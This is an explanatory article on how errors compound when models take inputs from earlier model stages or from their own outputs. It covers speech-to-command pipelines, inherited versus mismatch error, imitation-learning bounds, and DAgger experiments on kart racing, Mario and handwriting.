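# Compounding errors when models learn from inputs produced by earlier model stages

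## What goes wrong when a model's inputs come from another model

Many machine-learning systems are sequences of models in which each later model takes an earlier model's output as input. A voice assistant turns sound into text and then text into a command. A weather model computes tomorrow's weather from today's and uses the result as its starting point for the day after. Errors in such a sequence can compound, because an early mistake changes the input to later models, which then make additional mistakes and pass those on too. How fast this happens, and what anyone can do about it, depends a good deal on the later models' training data.

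### A voice command goes wrong

*Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice-command system made of two models. Whisper large-v3, a speech recogniser, transcribes the user's speech. A language model with about 3 billion parameters then converts the transcript into a structured command with an action, an object and a location. The team trained the language model for this task on about 23,000 smart-home commands in correct written form, none of which came from the recogniser.

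In one noisy test recording, the user says "Heat down", which Whisper transcribes as "Feet down." The language model then outputs an instruction to deactivate an object called "feet" instead of one to decrease the heat. It copied the wrong object from the transcript, but it also got the action wrong, even though Whisper transcribed "down" correctly.

The language model got every test command right when given correct transcripts. It got 98.2% right when given Whisper's transcripts of clean recordings, and 82.5% when the recordings had background chatter only 5 decibels quieter than the speaker.

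Each model in such a sequence, or each call of a model that runs many times, is a *stage*. Earlier stages are *upstream* and later ones are *downstream*. A *gold input* is the correct input, taken from human annotation or real data, such as "Heat down" for the language model. A *predicted input* is one that an upstream model produces in use, such as "Feet down."

### Inherited error and mismatch error

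*Mismatch error* is the extra error that a stage makes because its inputs differ from those it had in training. For example, when Whisper transcribes "heat down" as "feet down" in a smart-home command, a language model trained only on correct transcripts may misinterpret it. A model trained on Whisper's noisy transcripts could probably learn to infer what was meant, just as anyone who had looked through a few hundred of them would guess it.

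Another user in the same tests asks, "is it going to rain on monday". The transcript reads "Is it going straight on Monday?", which loses the word "rain", and the output is a query about transport. A retrained model might learn to guess that the user means the weather, since people do ask assistants about it, but it would be wrong for a user who wanted directions. *Inherited error* is error that a stage cannot avoid because something upstream lost or falsified information it needed. Retraining the downstream stage can remove only mismatch error. A comparable model that took the audio directly got both commands right, so "rain" was recoverable from the sound and was lost in the transcript.

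A single sentence can contain both inherited errors and new ones. In *Assessing the Tolerance of Neural Machine Translation Systems Against Speech Recognition Errors*, Ruiz, Di Gangi and colleagues (2019) fed speech recogniser output to a neural English–French translator trained on clean transcripts of talks. The recogniser transcribed "And he emailed me this picture" as "An emailed me this picture", which the translator rendered as "une photo m'a envoyé cette photo" ("a photo sent me this photo"). The translator inherited the missing "he" but added the extra photo. It added no second photo when given the correct transcript, and neither did an older phrase-based translator given the faulty one, though that translator also got the start of the sentence wrong. In another sentence, the recogniser dropped only the "-ed" of "stepped back", but the neural translator also garbled "cold, hard center",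 which the recogniser had transcribed correctly.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) formalize this distinction in *Fixes That Fail* by splitting the downstream model's excess error over the best achievable. Inherited error, which they call upstream error, is the part that would remain even with the best possible downstream model for the upstream outputs it actually gets. The rest arises because the downstream model's class of functions is too narrow or it has too little training data. Mismatch has no separate term because Wu and colleagues assume that developers retrain the downstream model whenever the upstream one changes. Without retraining, mismatch would add to the downstream model's share of the error.

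Their analysis also implies that improving an upstream model can make a downstream model worse. Suppose an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same internal representation. A downstream model that uses those representations to identify breeds gets worse, and retraining it does not restore its accuracy because the representations have lost the information that distinguished the breeds.

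Speech translation has chained recognisers to translators since the late 1980s. Sperber and Paulik (2020), in *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise*, name three problems with this approach: erroneous early decisions, mismatched source language (the translator is designed for tidy written text but gets unpunctuated speech) and information loss. The mismatched language corresponds to mismatch error, and the other two mostly to inherited error. Information can be lost even when the recogniser makes no mistakes. In their example, "This is my niece, Lucy" may introduce Lucy or address her. Japanese requires a different sentence for each meaning, but only the speaker's intonation distinguishes them, and even a flawless transcript omits it.

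Many downstream errors happen because a stage gets a good input wrong, not because of inherited errors or mismatch. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) traced errors through a pipeline that classifies comments from peer reviews and then adjudicates conflicts between reviewers and authors, or among reviewers. Entries with an upstream fault accounted for 15.73% of the downstream error on one path and 3.17% on the other, so propagation is a minor problem where the upstream stages are this accurate.

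### Training inputs and inputs in use

*Covariate shift* is the general term for a difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it receives in use. Here the system's own earlier outputs cause the shift.

Robotics researchers ran into this problem early in imitation learning, where a machine learns a task from demonstrations. The simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes as directly replicating the desired behaviour. Researchers record the situations an *expert* reached and what the expert did in each, then use these records to train a *policy*, a rule that picks an action for every situation. A well-known early case is ALVINN, a Carnegie Mellon project from 1988 whose network, with a single hidden layer of five units, mapped small camera images to driving actions. Pure behaviour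 cloning runs into difficulty here because good drivers seldom leave the lane. If the policy steers slightly wide, the next image shows a view that the demonstrations hardly contain.

Text generators usually learn in a similar way. Under *teacher forcing*, a model learns to predict the next word of a sentence from the correct earlier words. In use, it predicts from the words it has produced itself. Researchers call the resulting covariate shift *exposure bias*.

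A *rollout* is a run in which a model's outputs become its later inputs. Its *horizon*, written T, is the number of steps or stages it contains. *On-policy data* is training data whose situations came from the learner's own rollouts instead of the expert's.

### Chains and loops

A chain of separately trained stages and a single model that repeatedly reads its own output have the same basic problem, but their differences affect how it can be fixed.

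In a chain, the upstream output does not depend on the downstream model, so an engineer can run the recogniser once over all the training recordings, and the transcripts stay representative until someone replaces the recogniser. The right answer also stays the same however Whisper transcribes the request, because the user still wanted less heat.

Training is harder in a loop, where a model's inputs depend on its own earlier outputs, than in a chain of separate stages. Every update to the model changes the inputs it will later receive, so rollouts from last week's version become outdated. The recorded answer may also no longer fit the model's inputs. If the reference sentence begins "The cat sat" and the model has begun with "Two dogs", the reference's next word is a poor training target. Loops also tend to be long, with hundreds of steps where a chain may have two or three stages.

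Training the stages of a chain together as one model would avoid some of these problems, but it is often impossible in practice. Wu and colleagues list reasons: a cloud provider owns one of the models, the parts run in incompatible software, one part needs an update every few hours, or some part does not allow the gradient calculations that joint training needs. Chains also still perform well. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared chained speech translators with language models that take speech directly and found the chains the most reliable overall, although the best direct models matched or beat them in several settings.

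### The four-way test

It is easy to measure how much worse a stage does on predicted inputs than on gold ones, but that drop combines the two kinds of error. In *PCFBench*, Chen, Shu and Ren (2026) ran a four-stage pipeline for designing optical fibres, with GPT-4o-mini at every stage. The final design step's success rate was 0.785 when each stage received perfect upstream answers and 0.655 when each received the actual outputs of earlier stages. Lost information, unfamiliar inputs or both could explain the 0.13 difference.

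A more detailed case comes from *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026), on software for documenting Irabu, a Southern Ryukyuan language. A tagger labels each word's part of speech, and a second model uses the labels to write a gloss, a short annotation of the word's meaning and grammar. Where the tagger was right, glossing accuracy was nearly the same with predicted tags (0.960) as with gold ones (0.963). On the 34 of 405 test words where it was wrong, switching from gold to predicted tags turned 44.1% of the glosses from correct to incorrect. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between training and use, since the glossing model's training data contained no wrong tags. That is plausible, but when a tag is wrong, the glossing model also lacks the information the right tag would have provided. Finding out how many of the errors were avoidable would require training a glossing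 model on the tagger's own output.

The full test therefore trains the downstream stage twice, on gold and on predicted inputs, and tests each version on both. The letters stand for error rates:

| | Tested on gold inputs | Tested on predicted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gold inputs | a | b |
| Trained on predicted inputs | c | d |

The total drop, b − a, is the sum of b − d and d − a. The models behind b and d are tested on the same inputs, so b − d measures mismatch error. The part that is left after retraining, d − a, estimates inherited error. The remaining cell, c, shows whether training on flawed inputs has made the stage worse on clean ones.

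For the voice commands at 5 decibels, a is 0 and b is 17.5%. If a model trained on equally noisy transcripts had an error rate of 10% (an invented figure), 7.5 percentage points would be mismatch error and 10 would be inherited error.

The split depends on the quality of the retrained model. If that model has too little data, d is too high and some avoidable error is counted as inherited. The test also cannot measure the loss of information that the gold input lacks. For example, human transcripts also omit the intonation that settles the meaning of the Lucy sentence, so that loss is already included in a.

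Some studies compare only b and d, which is the informative comparison for mismatch. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) did this for classifiers of German dialect speech, training six extra systems on text from the same recognisers that transcribed the test data. *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution* (2025) did it for models that identify speakers from transcripts. On machine transcripts, the speaker models trained on human transcripts did slightly worse than those trained on matching machine transcripts, so there was a small mismatch error. Fewer studies report all four cells, but some on speech and image generators do.

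When nobody retrains the downstream model, the evidence has to be indirect. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, gave four language models a passage and a Whisper transcript of a spoken question about it. Under the heaviest noise, all four kept roughly two thirds of the score they reached with the original question, although their absolute scores differed widely. Adding a note that the question might contain transcription errors did not reliably help. Jung and Choi conclude that the recogniser had lost the information. The results suggest this, but the four models could also share a weakness because they were trained mainly on clean text. In one example, Whisper transcribed "Qing dynasty" as "first dynasty", but the passage was about the Qing calendar, so a careful reader could have worked out what the question meant.

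### Two calculations

Suppose each step of a run has a 1% chance of an error, regardless of what happened before. The chance that all T steps go right is 0.99 to the power T. For T = 200 that is about 0.13, so the chance of at least one error is about 0.87. That chance reaches 50% at 69 steps. For 90% of 200-step runs to be free of errors, the error rate per step would have to be about 0.05%.

This arithmetic assumes independent errors at a constant rate. Reading 0.87 as a *failure* rate also assumes that errors are never repaired, which is often false. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models the effect of an upstream error in self-driving software as decaying exponentially over time, because new input keeps overriding the old.

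The size of errors calls for a different calculation. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, compare a pipeline of fitted stages with an ideal pipeline of exact ones. Let e_k be the distance between their outputs after stage k, ε_k the most that the fitted stage adds by itself, and L_k the most by which stage k magnifies a discrepancy in its input. Then

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_(k−1), with e_0 = 0.

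Written out over the whole pipeline, every stage's own error gets multiplied by the L of each stage after it. With ε = 0.01 throughout, the bound comes to:

| Stages | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 66 |

When L is below 1, old errors fade about as fast as new ones arrive. When L is exactly 1, errors add up, and above 1 they grow geometrically. *On Error Propagation of Diffusion Models* (2023) similarly concludes that an "amplification factor" determines whether errors accumulate in image generators that remove noise step by step.

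These figures are upper bounds, and a real pipeline may stay far below them. They also require a sensible measure of distance between outputs, which is easy to define for temperatures and hard for sentences. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) get around this for systems of cooperating language-model agents. They run each question with and without an injected error, and another language model scores how far the texts diverge. From these scores they fit each agent's typical response, a measured quantity related to L_k, and multiply the responses along the paths between agents. The predicted sensitivity of whole systems had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured sensitivity, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression from injected error to final output. Many of the errors faded. A factual error given to one agent lowered final accuracy by about 2 to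 4 points on average, while the same error in the input that all agents shared lowered it by 16 to 27.

Neither calculation includes mismatch error that grows as inputs drift. The 1% error rate is still 1% at step 150, even if the inputs by then look nothing like the training data. In the bound, ε_k has to hold for every possible input, so a developer who measures 0.01 on gold inputs and uses that value has assumed that mismatch adds no error. If each unit of drift in the input instead adds one unit of error, a stage with L = 0.5 behaves like one with L = 1.5, and the ten-stage figure rises from 0.02 to 1.13. In behaviour cloning, total error grows with the square of T in the worst case, and some language models make errors more often as a run goes on.

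Speech translation had a remedy for mismatch error by 2018. *The MeMAD Submission to the IWSLT 2018 Speech Translation Task* (2018) describes running a speech recogniser over an entire training corpus of TED talks and training the translator on the output, mistakes included, instead of on human transcripts. This required recordings of the training sentences, a recogniser that could be run as often as needed, and translations that stayed correct whatever the recogniser wrote. Other settings lack some of these conditions. A driving policy that has left the road has no recorded correct action for its new position, and a model that reads its own text changes its inputs whenever it trains.

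## Learning to drive a simulated kart: the quadratic bound and dataset aggregation

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, tested behaviour cloning on Star Track, a course in the racing game Super Tux Kart. The course floats in space, so a kart that leaves the road falls off. They recorded a person driving laps, paired each screen image with the joystick position, and fitted a formula that turns an image into a steering value. A kart steered by this formula fell off about three or four times a lap.

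The cause was covariate shift. The driver had stayed near the middle of the road, so the formula had almost no examples of what to do when its own small errors brought the kart near the edge.

*An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, considers two more ordinary explanations for such a failure: overfitting and a formula that is too simple. The error on images held out of training was close to the error on the training images, so the formula had not overfit. It was not too simple either, because the same kind of formula later drove the course without falling after training on different data.

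### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the kart is off the road and 0 otherwise. J(π) is the expected total cost of a policy π over T steps, and J(π*) is the expert's.

The situations in a run depend on who is driving. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the *expert's* situations, meaning the chance that it picks a different action from the expert in a situation drawn at random from the expert's runs. An ordinary test on held-out demonstrations estimates this number. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, a run of T steps would contain Tε of them on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of T instead:

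J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One way to derive this is to follow a run up to the learner's first mistake.

1. Start the learner and the expert in the same situation, with the same luck. As long as they choose the same actions, they stay in the same situations and pay the same costs.
2. Let ε_t be the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert reaches at step t. For the first disagreement to come at step t, the learner must still be where the expert would be and must choose differently there. The chance of this is at most ε_t.
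3. After that, the learner may be anywhere. At worst it pays 1 at every remaining step, including step t, while the expert pays nothing. That adds at most T − t + 1.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most the sum of ε_t · (T − t + 1) over all steps. Since T − t + 1 is never more than T, and the ε_t add up to Tε, the sum is at most T · Tε = T²ε.

Step 3 makes the bound pessimistic by assuming that a learner never recovers from its first mistake. Step 4 also loosens the bound. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is εT(T + 1)/2, about half the bound. The lecture notes by Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal (2025), *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL*, reach nearly the same figure, εT(T − 1)/2, by counting only the steps after the mistake.

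The proof treats each action as either matching the driver's or not, which suits button presses. A steering value hardly ever matches exactly, so for the kart the bound is a guide to what can go wrong, not a literal count.

### Can it really get that bad?

Matti Kääriäinen gave an example in 2006 in which mistakes do grow this way. It concerns a sequence of binary labels, where a classifier predicts each label from the one before. Training uses the correct previous label, and the classifier's error rate under those conditions is ε. When it reads its own previous output instead, the expected number of mistakes in a sequence of length T is

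T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A simple case that yields this formula is a sequence in which every label should repeat the previous one, and the classifier copies wrongly with probability ε. After one error, it keeps copying the wrong label until a second error flips it back. The chance of a wrong label at step t is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, and summing this over all T steps gives the formula.

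With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes is about 4.7, compared with 0.1 without compounding. For a sequence of 1,000 labels, the figures are about 284 and 1. In the long run half the labels are wrong, so a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time in testing eventually does no better than chance. In *Search-based Structured Prediction*, Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009) use this result to argue against training such classifiers on correct previous labels.

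The bound for T = 100 is 10, about twice Kääriäinen's figure. An example in lecture slides by Janson (2024), *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, comes much closer to the bound. The expert moves from a starting state to a good state and stays there, earning one point per step. The learner takes a wrong turn at the start with probability Tε and then stays in a third state, where it earns nothing. Its average error rate in the expert's situations is still ε, because the expert is in the starting state for only one of the T steps. With the same numbers, 10% of runs fail at the first step and lose 99 points each, an expected loss of 9.9.

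Both learners have an error rate of 0.1% on the expert's data. Janson's learner loses twice as much because all its errors come at the start, when an error can cause the most loss. The average error rate does not reflect when errors happen.

### Forward training

Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, *forward training*, uses a separate policy for every step and trains them in order. The first policy learns from the expert's actions at step 1. That policy then takes the first step in a new set of runs before the expert takes over, which produces training data for step 2. In general, the policy for step t learns from the expert's actions in the situations that the trained policies for steps 1 to t − 1 lead to. If an early policy tends to drift left, the training data for later policies includes the expert steering back.

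This corresponds directly to training a pipeline in order, where each stage trains on the outputs of the finished stages before it, as the translator in the MeMAD system did. Pipelines are easier because they already have a separate model for every stage and usually need no new labels, whereas a person must supply a new steering value for each new position of the kart.

The guarantee for forward training is

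J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in the learner's own situations, averaged over the steps, because the learner now trains on those situations. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A smaller u means that mistakes are easier to recover from.

The proof compares a series of mixed runs. Let J_t be the expected cost when the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Then J_0 is the expert's cost, J_T is the learner's, and the difference between them is a sum of small changes:

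J(π) − J(π*) = (J_1 − J_0) + (J_2 − J_1) + … + (J_T − J_(T−1))

Each change, J_t − J_(t−1), compares two runs that differ only in who acts at step t. The learner drives both runs up to step t − 1, so they reach step t in the same kinds of situation, and the expert drives both from step t + 1 onwards. If the learner picks the same action as the expert at step t, the cost stays the same; otherwise it rises by at most u. Each change is therefore at most u times the learner's error rate at step t, and the T changes add up to at most uTε.

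### What u measures

If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is 1, because a wrong action adds 1 to the cost and the expert, who takes over for the rest of the run, adds nothing. The guarantee then becomes Tε, the same as if mistakes did not affect later inputs.

For other cost functions, u depends on the task. Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a flat field, who can correct a bad step with the next one, to a walker on a narrow mountain ridge. Both may misstep equally often, but a single misstep on the ridge can be fatal. Then u can be as large as T, so the bound becomes T²ε again and training on the learner's own situations has no guaranteed advantage over behaviour cloning. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.3 if a mistake adds at most 3 to the total cost and 10 if it can add 100.

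*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the bad case as an environment with hard branches between good and bad outcomes, where even optimal actions are useless after the first mistake. In Star Track, the expert can still recover, because the game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the road. If the expert takes over after a mistake, the mistake probably leads to only about one fall.

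In a pipeline, u corresponds closely to inherited error, because it measures the damage that remains when every later stage is as good as the expert. Losing "rain" from the question about the weather does a lot of damage, while replacing "Heat down" with "Feet down" does much less. Forward training removes the mismatch but does not change the inherited error.

### From many policies to one

Forward training is impractical for the kart. A lap takes about 1,000 steering decisions, so it would require training about 1,000 policies one after another, and there would be no usable driver until the last one was finished. A practical method has to train one policy that handles every step.

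Daumé and colleagues had already proposed such a method, SEARN, for tasks like labelling the words of a sentence. It starts with a policy that takes the right answers from the training labels. In each round, SEARN runs the current policy over the training data, tries every label at each position and uses the current policy to finish the sequence. It then trains a new classifier on the loss that results from each label, and this classifier takes over a randomly chosen fraction of the decisions. After enough rounds, the original policy, which needs the right answers, makes almost no decisions, and SEARN drops it.

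The guarantee grows almost linearly with T, but it requires 2T³ ln T rounds, or about 9 million for T = 100. Daumé and colleagues consider this far too pessimistic, and in practice they use held-out data to choose the fraction and decide when to stop.

SMILe, from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 paper, applies a similar idea to imitation learning. It starts with the expert in control and adds a newly trained policy to a random mixture in every round, which shrinks the expert's share of the decisions. The final controller picks one of the trained policies at random at each step, which is a weakness because the early policies stay in the mixture. In the kart experiment, each new policy took 10% of the expert's remaining share, for 20 rounds. After the expert is removed, the first policy, which trained only on the expert's driving, still makes about one decision in nine.

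### DAgger, line by line

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, keeps the data from every round instead of the policies. Ross and colleagues set it out as follows.

1. **Start with an empty dataset D and any initial policy.**
2. **In round i, let the expert make a fraction β_i of the decisions, at random, and the current policy the rest.** Usually β_1 = 1, so the first round consists of ordinary demonstrations. The fraction then shrinks, for example by half each round, or drops straight to 0.
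3. **Run this mixture for T steps, several times.** The runs reach the situations that the current policy gets itself into.
4. **Record the expert's action for every situation reached.** The expert labels each one no matter who was driving. When the learner drives, the expert's steering goes into the data but does not move the kart.
5. **Add the new examples to D.** The old ones stay, which stops the policy from forgetting how to drive down the middle of the road while it learns to recover from the edge.
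6. **Train the next policy on all of D, and return to line 2.** After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

Mixing in the expert is optional. It is meant to keep the first few policies, which make many mistakes, from filling the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

Line 6 trains the new policy on situations that earlier policies reached, which may not prepare it for the situations it will reach itself. Ross and colleagues address this concern with a result from online learning, a branch of theory in which a learner has to commit to a choice before it sees the test.

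Each round of DAgger fits this description. The policy for round i is fixed first, and its own runs then determine the situations it is tested on. Its loss is its average disagreement with the expert in those situations. The average *regret* after N rounds is the average loss of the policies minus that of the best single policy in the class, chosen with hindsight and tested on all the same situations. An algorithm is *no-regret* if this difference shrinks to zero as N grows.

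Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best up to now. This strategy, called follow-the-leader, is no-regret if the loss function is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Informally, this is because each new batch is a smaller share of the dataset. After 100 equal rounds, the newest batch is only 1% of the data, so the policy changes little between rounds and the situations it reaches look much like those already in the data.

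The rest of the argument is short. Let ε_N be the loss of the best single policy in hindsight and γ_N the average regret. The policies' average loss in their own situations is then at most ε_N + γ_N, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. That policy has a low error rate in its *own* situations, which is all that the proof for forward training needs, so its extra cost is at most uT(ε_N + γ_N). Since γ_N shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, running about uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, makes the regret term a constant:

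J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

O(1) is a term that does not grow with T. Letting the expert drive part of the time adds another error, because the kart then does not go exactly where the learner alone would have taken it, but this error fades if β_i shrinks quickly enough.

### How much the guarantee promises

The guarantee is that at least one of the N policies is good, though not necessarily the last. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* notes that the last one is often good enough.

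More importantly, ε_N can be much larger than the error rate in behaviour cloning, because it is one policy's error on the situations encountered in all the rounds, including the erratic driving of the early ones. A policy simple enough to learn from a few laps might fit the middle of the road or the edges well, but not both. According to the textbook, either the learning problem becomes too hard for the model, or DAgger finds a policy whose mistakes grow only in proportion to T.

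The result above also assumes unlimited runs in every round. With only a few runs per round, Ross and colleagues' guarantee needs a number of rounds that grows with the square of uT. Taken literally, with T around 1,000, this would be an impractical number of rounds, but the kart needed only 15. Part of the explanation may be that 1,000 is the wrong value for T. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating T as an effective horizon, the length of time for which one mistake can have consequences. For a kart that makes five decisions a second and can straighten up in a few seconds, this might be ten or twenty steps.

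Neural networks fall outside the theory because their loss functions are not convex. The textbook reports that DAgger works remarkably well even when the formal conditions are not met. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the bounds assume no regret and that a low loss is achievable in the situations visited, and that they do not guarantee performance with finite data.

### The kart, Mario and handwriting

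Ross and colleagues shrank each screen image to 25 by 19 pixels and computed the steering as a weighted sum of the colour values, while the kart moved at a fixed speed. They ran DAgger and SMILe for 20 rounds of one lap each. After the first round, DAgger's policy controlled the kart alone. They measured performance by counting falls per lap.

Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert. The laps were much alike, so later ones added little about how to recover from the edge of the track. SMILe did better but still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds, which Ross and colleagues attribute partly to its random choice among policies. DAgger almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. It also steered more smoothly than SMILe.

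All three methods used the same kind of formula and the same source of expert labels. Behaviour cloning and DAgger differed in which situations the expert labelled, so the result is strong evidence that covariate shift was the problem.

The second experiment used Super Mario Bros. The expert was a near-optimal planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly. Five times a second, the learner chose among four buttons based on a description of the nearby screen, the last few images and its own recent actions. Each method collected 5,000 examples per round for 20 rounds, and the score was the average distance Mario travelled on randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

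Here the cloned policy failed differently. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the training data had no examples of Mario standing against one. The cloned policy got stuck there, and extra demonstrations did not help. All the interactive methods eventually learned to get free, because their own runs put them in that position and the planner labelled it.

DAgger got Mario further than SMILe and every setting of SEARN that the team tried. Its average distance was 2,980 when the learner controlled Mario alone after the first round and 3,030 when the planner's share of control halved each round. The small advantage of halving may come from more varied data. A learner that has sole control in the early rounds produces thousands of nearly identical examples of Mario stuck in the same place. A planner that occasionally takes over can free him. Reducing the planner's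 share by only a tenth each round worked less well, and the policy was still improving after 20 rounds.

The third task was reading handwritten words one letter at a time. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 letters, split into ten parts. Each part served once as the test set, with the other nine used for training. For each letter, the classifier received a small black-and-white image and its own prediction for the previous letter.

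| Training method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter by itself | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| With the previous letter, using DAgger | 85.5% |

The gap between the last two rows, 1.9 percentage points, is roughly the mismatch error, since both classifiers read their own predictions during the test. This error is modest compared with the kart's. The words average only about eight letters, and the image of the current letter stays correct even when the previous prediction is wrong. Even the most abrupt form of SEARN, which replaces the whole policy in every round, did about as well as DAgger here, although it was unstable in the Mario game. Ross and colleagues attribute the difference to how little of the handwriting input depends on the policy.

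Handwriting recognition is a loop because the classifier takes its own earlier predictions as input. As in a pipeline, however, the correct labels don't depend on those predictions. For example, the third letter of "heat" is "a" whatever the classifier predicted for the second. The dataset can therefore act as the expert, and DAgger needs no one to provide new labels.

### What DAgger requires

DAgger requires running the learner during training. In a game this takes only time, and a fall off Star Track provides useful data. On a real road it would be dangerous, because in the second round a policy trained only on good driving would control the car. Letting the expert make some of the decisions reduces the danger but does not remove it.

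DAgger can still work on real vehicles. *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* describes a small aircraft that used it to learn to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In its remaining crashes, the aircraft would dodge one tree, lose sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. These crashes had little to do with unfamiliar situations. The policy had no memory, so its input lacked the information it needed, and more labels would not have supplied it.

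The other requirement is an expert who can label whatever situation the learner reaches. The planner in the Mario game could do this indefinitely, but *Physical AI* notes how much effort it takes people to label every state. The task is also odd, since the driver has to keep steering a kart that does not respond. Spencer and colleagues describe the task as cognitively demanding and consider it impractical in many settings. If the expert instead shares control with the policy, constant switching between their actions makes the system oscillate, and the expert then struggles to give useful corrections, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026).

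In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches the policy drive, takes over when the system enters an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe. This is easier and safer, but it relies on the expert noticing trouble in time.

Neither requirement matters where behaviour cloning is good enough. Later theory has also narrowed the gap between training on expert data alone and training interactively. For language-model agents, a stronger model can sometimes take the expert's place. Interactive training is harder to apply to a text generator trained on reference sentences, because there is usually no expert to show how a sentence the generator began should continue.

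## When training on expert data alone is enough

The quadratic bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε, limits the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's for a fixed error rate per step, ε. In practice, a developer collects n demonstrations and trains on them, and the result determines ε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) therefore analyzes how the gap depends on n and T. For a large class of problems, it grows only in proportion to T, which researchers had previously thought required interactive methods such as DAgger.

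### Mistakes per run

The learner in Janson's example takes a wrong turn at the start of 10% of its 100-step runs, which gives it an ε of 0.1% and an expected loss of 9.9 points. Longer runs don't make the first turn harder to learn. If the runs lasted 1,000 steps and the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the learner would presumably still get that turn wrong about 10% of the time and lose about 100 points, ten times as much as before. For ε to stay at 0.1%, it would have to take the wrong turn in every run, which would raise its loss about a hundredfold, to 999.

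The more useful number is p, the chance that the learner disagrees with the expert anywhere in a run. If the total cost of a run is at most R, the extra cost is at most R·p, because a run without a disagreement has the same cost as the expert's. When each step can have a cost of up to 1, R equals the number of steps T, and the bound grows linearly with T provided that p doesn't also grow with T.

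Foster and colleagues prove that p stays small if the expert is deterministic, the trainable class contains a policy that matches it exactly, and training uses the *logarithmic loss*. This loss adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded situations s and expert actions a, so it is small when the policy gives the expert's actions high probability. Language models normally train with it. Adding the logarithms over the steps of a run is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities of its actions. Multiplying that product by the probabilities of the environment's responses gives the probability of the whole run. Training therefore fits the distribution of whole runs, even though it computes the loss one step at a time.

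The *Hellinger distance* measures how good the fit is. For two distributions P and Q over possible runs, its square is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

with the sum taken over all runs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no run in common. If the expert always produces the same run and the learner produces it 90% of the time, D² is about 0.103, so for a deterministic expert D² is roughly the chance of a deviation.

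Let M be the number of policies in the trainable class. With probability at least 1 − δ, log-loss training brings D² down to 2·log(M/δ)/n or less. Foster and colleagues then show that the extra cost is at most 4R·D², which gives

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R·log(2M/δ)/n

With a million candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations bring the extra cost down to 0.1, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. A neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, so another measure of complexity has to replace log M. For linear policies, this measure is roughly the number of parameters.

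The step from D² to cost has three parts.

1. The extra cost is at most R·p, as above.
2. The chance p is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving. Until their first disagreement, both are in the same situations, so that disagreement is equally likely to turn up in either's runs.
3. For a deterministic expert, p is at most 4D².

The argument avoids the old factor of T in the second part. The quadratic bound starts from an error rate per step, so it has to allow for every mistake spoiling a different run, which the chance of a mistake per run already takes into account.

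A learner whose loss counts mismatched actions gets a guarantee similar to the one for the logarithmic loss if it matches every recorded action. Perfect fits are rare, however. If training stops slightly short of one, the bound for mismatch counting can multiply the shortfall by RT, while the bound for the logarithmic loss multiplies it only by R.

### Walkers, spaceships and brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. Each expert was a network trained by reinforcement learning. The learner had the same architecture but started from random weights, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps, and the team scaled the rewards so that the expert averaged about 1 at every length. This keeps R constant, so the theory predicts no growth with T.

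On Walker2d, the learner's shortfall hardly changed with the run length T. On BeamRider, it shrank slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

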